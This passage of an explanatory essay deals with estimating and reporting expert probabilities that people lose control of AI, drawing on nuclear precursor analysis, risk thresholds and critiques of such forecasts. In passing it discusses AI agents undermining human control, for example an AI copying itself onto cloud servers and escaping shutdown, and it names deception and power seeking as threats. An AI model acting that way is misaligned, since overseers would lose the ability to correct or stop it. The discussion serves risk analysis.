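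The organisers should depart from the default in a few cases. If the experts agree on how the world works and differ only in their measurements, as two people extending the same trend might, it is better to average their dates or take the median. If a panel contains several groups like this, Howerton and colleagues suggest it may need one rule within each group and another between them, so the organisers could take the median within each group and then average the groups' results. If the experts truly have separate evidence, the organisers should agree on a starting probability with them and update it on each piece in turn, without pushing anything away from 50%. If the panel will meet again after everyone has seen the same news, and its boxes will never change, the logarithmic pool is a reasonable choice.

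If the camps are far apart and the decision depends on which is right, the organisers should publish two curves. They should write down the rule for choosing between one curve and two before they see the answers, because afterwards some people will prefer 1.7% and others 10%.

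## Revising and reporting the estimate

A panel that finishes its work in December 2026 will probably have to answer again within months. Comparing the new answers with the old ones is harder than it looks, because "the next year" covers a different period each time the panel answers.

Suppose an expert gives loss of control a 4% chance by the end of 2027, 15% by the end of 2029 and 21% by the end of 2030. If people still have control on 1 January 2028 and she has learned nothing else, her figure for the end of 2029 falls to 11.5% (11 ÷ 96) because the danger in 2027 has passed. Her figure for "the next three years" rises from 15% to 17.7% (17 ÷ 96) because the period now includes 2030 instead of 2027. Both figures change even though she hasn't changed her mind. A panel should therefore track estimates for fixed end dates and report a rolling figure only alongside them.

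### What a revision reveals

A coherent forecaster can't expect her estimate for a fixed end date to rise or fall on average. If she knew that she would say 10% next month, she would already have a reason to say 10% today. A small fall can still be the most likely change. Over the first year, the expert above has a 96% chance of lowering the estimate from 15% to 11.5% and a 4% chance of seeing people lose control, which would raise it to 100%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two new estimates average 15%.

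The same rule limits how often large rises should happen. An estimate of 4% has at most a 40% chance of ever reaching 10%, because a 40% chance of 10% already averages to 4%, even if the estimate otherwise falls to zero.

Christiano's one-year figure rose from 4% to roughly 10% in ten weeks. If both figures were for the same event and the same year, the rise wouldn't show that the first figure was a mistake, because a coherent forecaster who starts at 4% can reach 10% up to 40% of the time. It would mean he had seen evidence about 2.7 times as likely if loss of control happens that year as if it doesn't, since the odds rose from 1:24 to 1:9.

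The second window also starts and ends ten weeks later, but that explains very little of the difference. If the hazard is constant within each period, his September figures give about 4.4% for the later window, up from 4%. His loose wording in November matters more. He told Patel that a hypothetical risk had become a "pretty severe" one even over the next 6 to 12 months, so his estimate probably did rise, but the two numbers don't show by how much.

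Christiano's rise from 4% in September to 10% in November doesn't imply that he will reach 16% in January, either. If he expected to give 16% then for the same event and date, he would give 16% now. Repeated rises are more suspicious than a single one. A coherent forecaster has at most an even chance of ever doubling her estimate, so she has at most a one in 32 chance of doubling it five times, from 1% to 32%. Someone whose estimates rise repeatedly like this on many questions is probably reacting to news too slowly.

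### What a quiet year teaches

If people keep control of AI, it takes many years to tell which of two forecasters is more accurate, even when one puts the yearly hazard at 0.1% and the other at 10%. Each year without a loss of control favours the lower forecast by a factor of only 1.11, so moving from even odds to ten to one takes about 22 years. A minister who trusted both forecasters equally would start with a hazard of 5.05% and lower it to 4.8% after one such year.

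Even that may be too large an update. Suppose both forecasters give powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving in the year, but one thinks people would lose control in half of such cases and the other thinks they would in one in 200. Their hazards are still 10% and 0.1%. But if powerful AI plainly hasn't arrived by December, the quiet year is no evidence about which of them is right, because both gave that outcome an 80% chance.

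### Learning from near misses

Nuclear regulators, who have few meltdowns to learn from, study near misses as well. The Lewis review of WASH-1400 recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse "precursors", events that could have led to an accident but didn't. After Three Mile Island the commission set up a programme to do so. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains how it works:

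1. Plants report certain failures and shutdowns. A national laboratory checks each report against a list of criteria, such as a loss of outside power, and drops about 85% of them.
2. Analysts change a risk model of that particular plant to match what happened. Equipment that failed counts as failed, and the rest keeps its usual chance of failing.
3. If the event was something like a sudden shutdown, the model gives the probability that it would have gone on to damage the core. If a safety system was merely out of order, the model gives the extra probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable.
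4. A second analyst and a manager review the work, and the plant's operator has 30 days to comment on any precursor.

The usual threshold for a precursor is one in a million. At one in 1,000 the event is "significant", and the commission reports it to Congress.

Suppose a storm cuts a nuclear plant's outside power while one of its two emergency generators is disassembled for maintenance. The other generator starts, and nothing is damaged. If generators fail to start one time in 50, and operators would then fail to restore power in time one time in 20, the probability of core damage was still one in 1,000. Analysts estimated a higher probability, six in 1,000, for a real case at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 2002, which combined cracked nozzles and damage to the top of the reactor vessel with two other weaknesses.

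In 2024 the programme reviewed 165 reports, analysed 24 events in more depth and identified ten precursors, one of which had no such report. The NRC's *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years. Two of them account for about 65% of the total risk, so the number of precursors is a poor guide to that risk. If half of the other 72 had never happened, the total would have been less than a fifth lower.

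Analysts could try the same method on AI incidents. Christiano writes that recent public incidents suggest that AI agents undermining human control is more than a theoretical possibility. But a nuclear analyst knows roughly how often generators fail, because engineers test them constantly. Nobody has a comparable record of how often cloud companies manage to shut down an AI that has copied itself onto their servers. Without that record, one panel member might give such an escape a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in permanent loss of control, while another might say 1 in 100. Jackson and colleagues describe networks of linked probabilities that analysts could update after each incident, but they also report that well-calibrated inputs from experts are hard to get.

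AI systems also change too fast. A reactor that came close to an accident last year is much the same this year, but an AI model may be obsolete in months, so after an AI incident the panel would have to ask what a more capable successor would have done in the same position.

Forecasters could still learn much faster from precursors. Suppose the worried forecaster expects five incidents a year in which an AI system temporarily defeats its developer's controls, and the sceptic expects one. If incidents happen independently, a year with five of them favours the worried forecaster by 57 to 1, and a year with none favours the sceptic by 55 to 1. Forecasters would learn more from either result than from 22 quiet years, but only about how common incidents are. The sceptic could accept five a year and still give each only a one in 1,000 chance of ending in permanent loss of control. Organisers should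 ask forecasters for that probability before the incidents happen. They should also publish scores for AI incidents as a ranking until there are records to support the absolute figures.

### A table for the person who decides

In September 2026 millions of people discovered that AI researchers put numbers on human extinction. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic over odds of "10%, 20%, sometimes far higher". A panel could give its readers more than a bare percentage, in a table like this (the numbers are invented):

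| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | People permanently lose the ability to stop or redirect AI systems that control something at least 10 million people depend on (full wording attached) |
| Condition | None, except in the last column, which assumes that no law, treaty or agreement between companies delays any AI model by more than 30 days |
| Date of elicitation | Final answers on 18 December 2026; next revision in June 2027 |
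| Pooling rule | Equally weighted mean of twelve people's cumulative probabilities; hazards calculated from that mean |

| Year | Yearly hazard | Cumulative risk (mean) | Median | Middle six answers | Lowest and highest | Mean without long delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 1% | 0.3% to 4% | 0.1%; 15% | 4% |
| 2028 | 4.3% | 7.3% | 3% | 1% to 9% | 0.2%; 32% | 10% |
| 2029 | 4.4% | 11.4% | 5.5% | 2% to 15% | 0.3%; 45% | 17% |
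| 2030 | 3.8% | 14.8% | 8% | 2.5% to 21% | 0.4%; 55% | 22% |
| 2031 | 3.5% | 17.7% | 10% | 3% to 27% | 0.5%; 62% | 27% |

The decimals let others check the arithmetic, but a minister's briefing should say "about 18% by the end of 2031" and explain that the hazard falls after 2029 partly because of the pooling.

The last column is there because the overall figure already allows for prevention. A reader's comment under the AI as Normal Technology essay gives the example of an asteroid. If people are certain to deflect it, the chance of a collision is about zero, but they still need to carry out the deflection.

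Whether to use the mean or the median depends on the decision. The twelve answers for 2031 were 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 27%, 32%, 45% and 62%. Suppose a safeguard is worth its cost only if the risk by then is above 12%. Only five of the twelve experts would buy it, and the median, 10%, is below the threshold. But a minister who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right should put the risk at the mean, about 18%, and buy the safeguard. The median better represents what a typical panel member thinks and helps check whether one extreme answer has produced the result, but the mean is the better guide to the risk itself, provided the minister trusts the twelve equally.

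### An interval that is too narrow

Simulations can hide this kind of spread. A preprint posted in June 2026 puts the probability of losing control of AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. For each of six threats, such as deception and power seeking, it multiplies a starting probability by the chances that two or three barriers fail, then adds the six products. The simulation repeats this calculation 1,000 times, drawing every input at random from a range.

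The interval is narrow largely because the draws are independent. When one input is too high, another is usually too low, and the errors cancel. Real errors may all be in the same direction. In the preprint's sensitivity test, moving the six starting probabilities together to the bottom or top of their ranges gives 8.2% or 17.9%, both well outside the interval. Moving the barriers' chances of failure as well gives about 4% or 30%. The same alignment techniques are also a barrier against three of the six threats, so if they fail against one, they may well fail against all three. The same common-cause problem made WASH-1400's error bands too narrow.

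A million runs would produce the same interval, because it shows only how much the total varies when each input varies separately. Anyone's uncertainty about the risk should be much larger. The central figure also includes about 2.5 percentage points from people misusing an obedient AI, which the specimen question excludes.

### How much risk is too much?

Christiano writes that the AI industry is not on track to reduce the risk to "an acceptable level", but he doesn't say what level that is. By contrast, the US nuclear regulator has numerical objectives, which NRC (1997) gives as one in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and one in 100,000 for a large early release of radioactivity.

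Christiano's 4% a year is 400 times the objective for core damage at a single reactor, but a fleet of 400 reactors, each exactly meeting that objective, would face about the same total risk. The main difference is that people kept running other reactors after Three Mile Island ruined one, while a permanent loss of control would leave nobody able to apply the lesson. The nuclear figures also come from models of known equipment, yet an NRC policy paper reserves the safety goals for general use and excludes them from decisions about particular licences.

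The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Shortform (2025), summarising an interview with him, gives the limit of one in 100 million as a yearly one. Hardly any published estimate would meet it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave extinction from AI by 2030 a median probability of 0.0001%, which is about one in eight million a year, or about twelve times Russell's looser limit.

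At the other extreme, the AI Futures Project suggests a ceiling of 1% existential risk a month for each company, which compounds to about 11% a year. That is about eleven million times Russell's looser limit of one in 100 million. Whether the panel's disagreement matters depends on which limit is used. In the specimen table, all twelve figures for 2027 are far above Russell's limit, but only one is above 11%.

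Most AI companies set limits on what a model can do, without stating how much risk they accept. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that a limit on risk is more principled but too hard to apply directly. Estimates are unreliable, and a company that has to stay below 1% has a reason to produce an estimate of 0.9%. The paper recommends that companies choose a risk limit, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and base decisions mainly on tests for those capabilities. It also cites the UK's nuclear rules, which treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Two limits with a wide band between them would suit AI better than a single limit, because experts' estimates are so far apart.

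In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to turn several companies' wording into common limits. For misuse, they multiplied the number of attacks a year by the chance of success and the harm from each, with and without AI. This gave illustrative figures for cyberattacks, but the evidence on biological weapons was too thin to support a limit. For AI that automates AI research, they proposed watching for a model that breaks the existing trend in AI progress. They set no numerical limit for loss of control because there is even less evidence about it.

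According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), many organisations instead use marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, and choose different baselines. This is dangerous when everyone shares the risk. If four companies each add one percentage point to the annual risk, each can call its own contribution small compared with that of the other three, but the world still faces a 4% risk each year.

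### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on these probabilities. They don't object to forecasting as an academic activity, and they accept that it may help companies. Their argument rests on several premises, some stronger than others.

*Governments owe people reasons.* A state should not limit people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden falls unevenly, as it would if the state restricted openly released models. The reply that allowing a dangerous technology also imposes a risk on people who could reasonably refuse it assumes the danger is real, which is the point in dispute. If governments owe people reasons, "the panel said 18%" is not a sufficient justification. Publishing the experts' reasons partly meets that obligation,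 and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves praise the 2022 tournament for its transparency.

*No similar events have happened.* Car insurers who choose different sets of past accidents might get estimates that differ by 20%. For AI, people have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as comparisons, but neither helps much in estimating whether anyone would lose control of a superintelligence. The lack of precedent applies less to the parts of the event than to the whole. Records of how well monitoring works, like those suggested for seed questions, would reduce the uncertainty in one step of the calculation but leave the final step, whether anyone could stop an escaped system, about as uncertain as before.

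*There is no theory to base the estimate on.* Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. This objection has no good answer for AI, and the June preprint shows that a formula can look precise without a theory behind it. But governments have to make other decisions without a theory, such as how far to support an ally against a nuclear power.

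The rest is guesswork, and forecasters disagree. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, at least 100 times the 25th percentile of the superforecasters' estimates. This disagreement is a strong objection to publishing one number without the spread, but a weaker objection to a policy that would be worth having whether the low or the high estimates are right.

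*Nobody can tell who is good at estimating these probabilities.* Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and a trillion with another.

But in that example, only one event in 100 is rare enough for the forecasters to differ, so organisers could test them on rare events alone. Suppose someone says 1% on each of 300 unrelated questions whose true probabilities are about one in a million. If she were right, there would be a 95% chance of at least one "yes", so 300 "no"s would be strong evidence that her forecasts were too high. For someone who says 4% each time, 74 questions would be enough. This test would identify people who overestimate the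 probability of rare events in general, although someone who forecasts other rare events well could still be wrong about AI.

*The estimates are probably too high.* Worried people are more likely to enter the field, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that in some circles a high p(doom) signals commitment. They add that one popular scoring rule penalizes a forecaster without limit for giving 0% to something that happens, so an unsure forecaster does best to report the higher end of her range. A footnote clarifies that the best figure to report is the mean, which is also the right one for deciding whether to run the risk.

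A mixed panel only partly corrects the selection effects, but there are also pressures in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge these opposing pressures but set them aside, because they put the burden of proof on whoever wants restrictions. They would also trust superforecasters over AI experts, but the superforecasters underestimated AI progress by more than the experts did on the tournament questions about it that have since resolved.

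Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, which they think would probably increase the risk, and should choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. In a comment on their essay at AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it, and that policies should also do well if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies "compatible with a range of possible estimates", but somebody still has to decide where that range ends, because a policy that is sensible if the risk is between 0.01% and 1% may be reckless if it is 18%.
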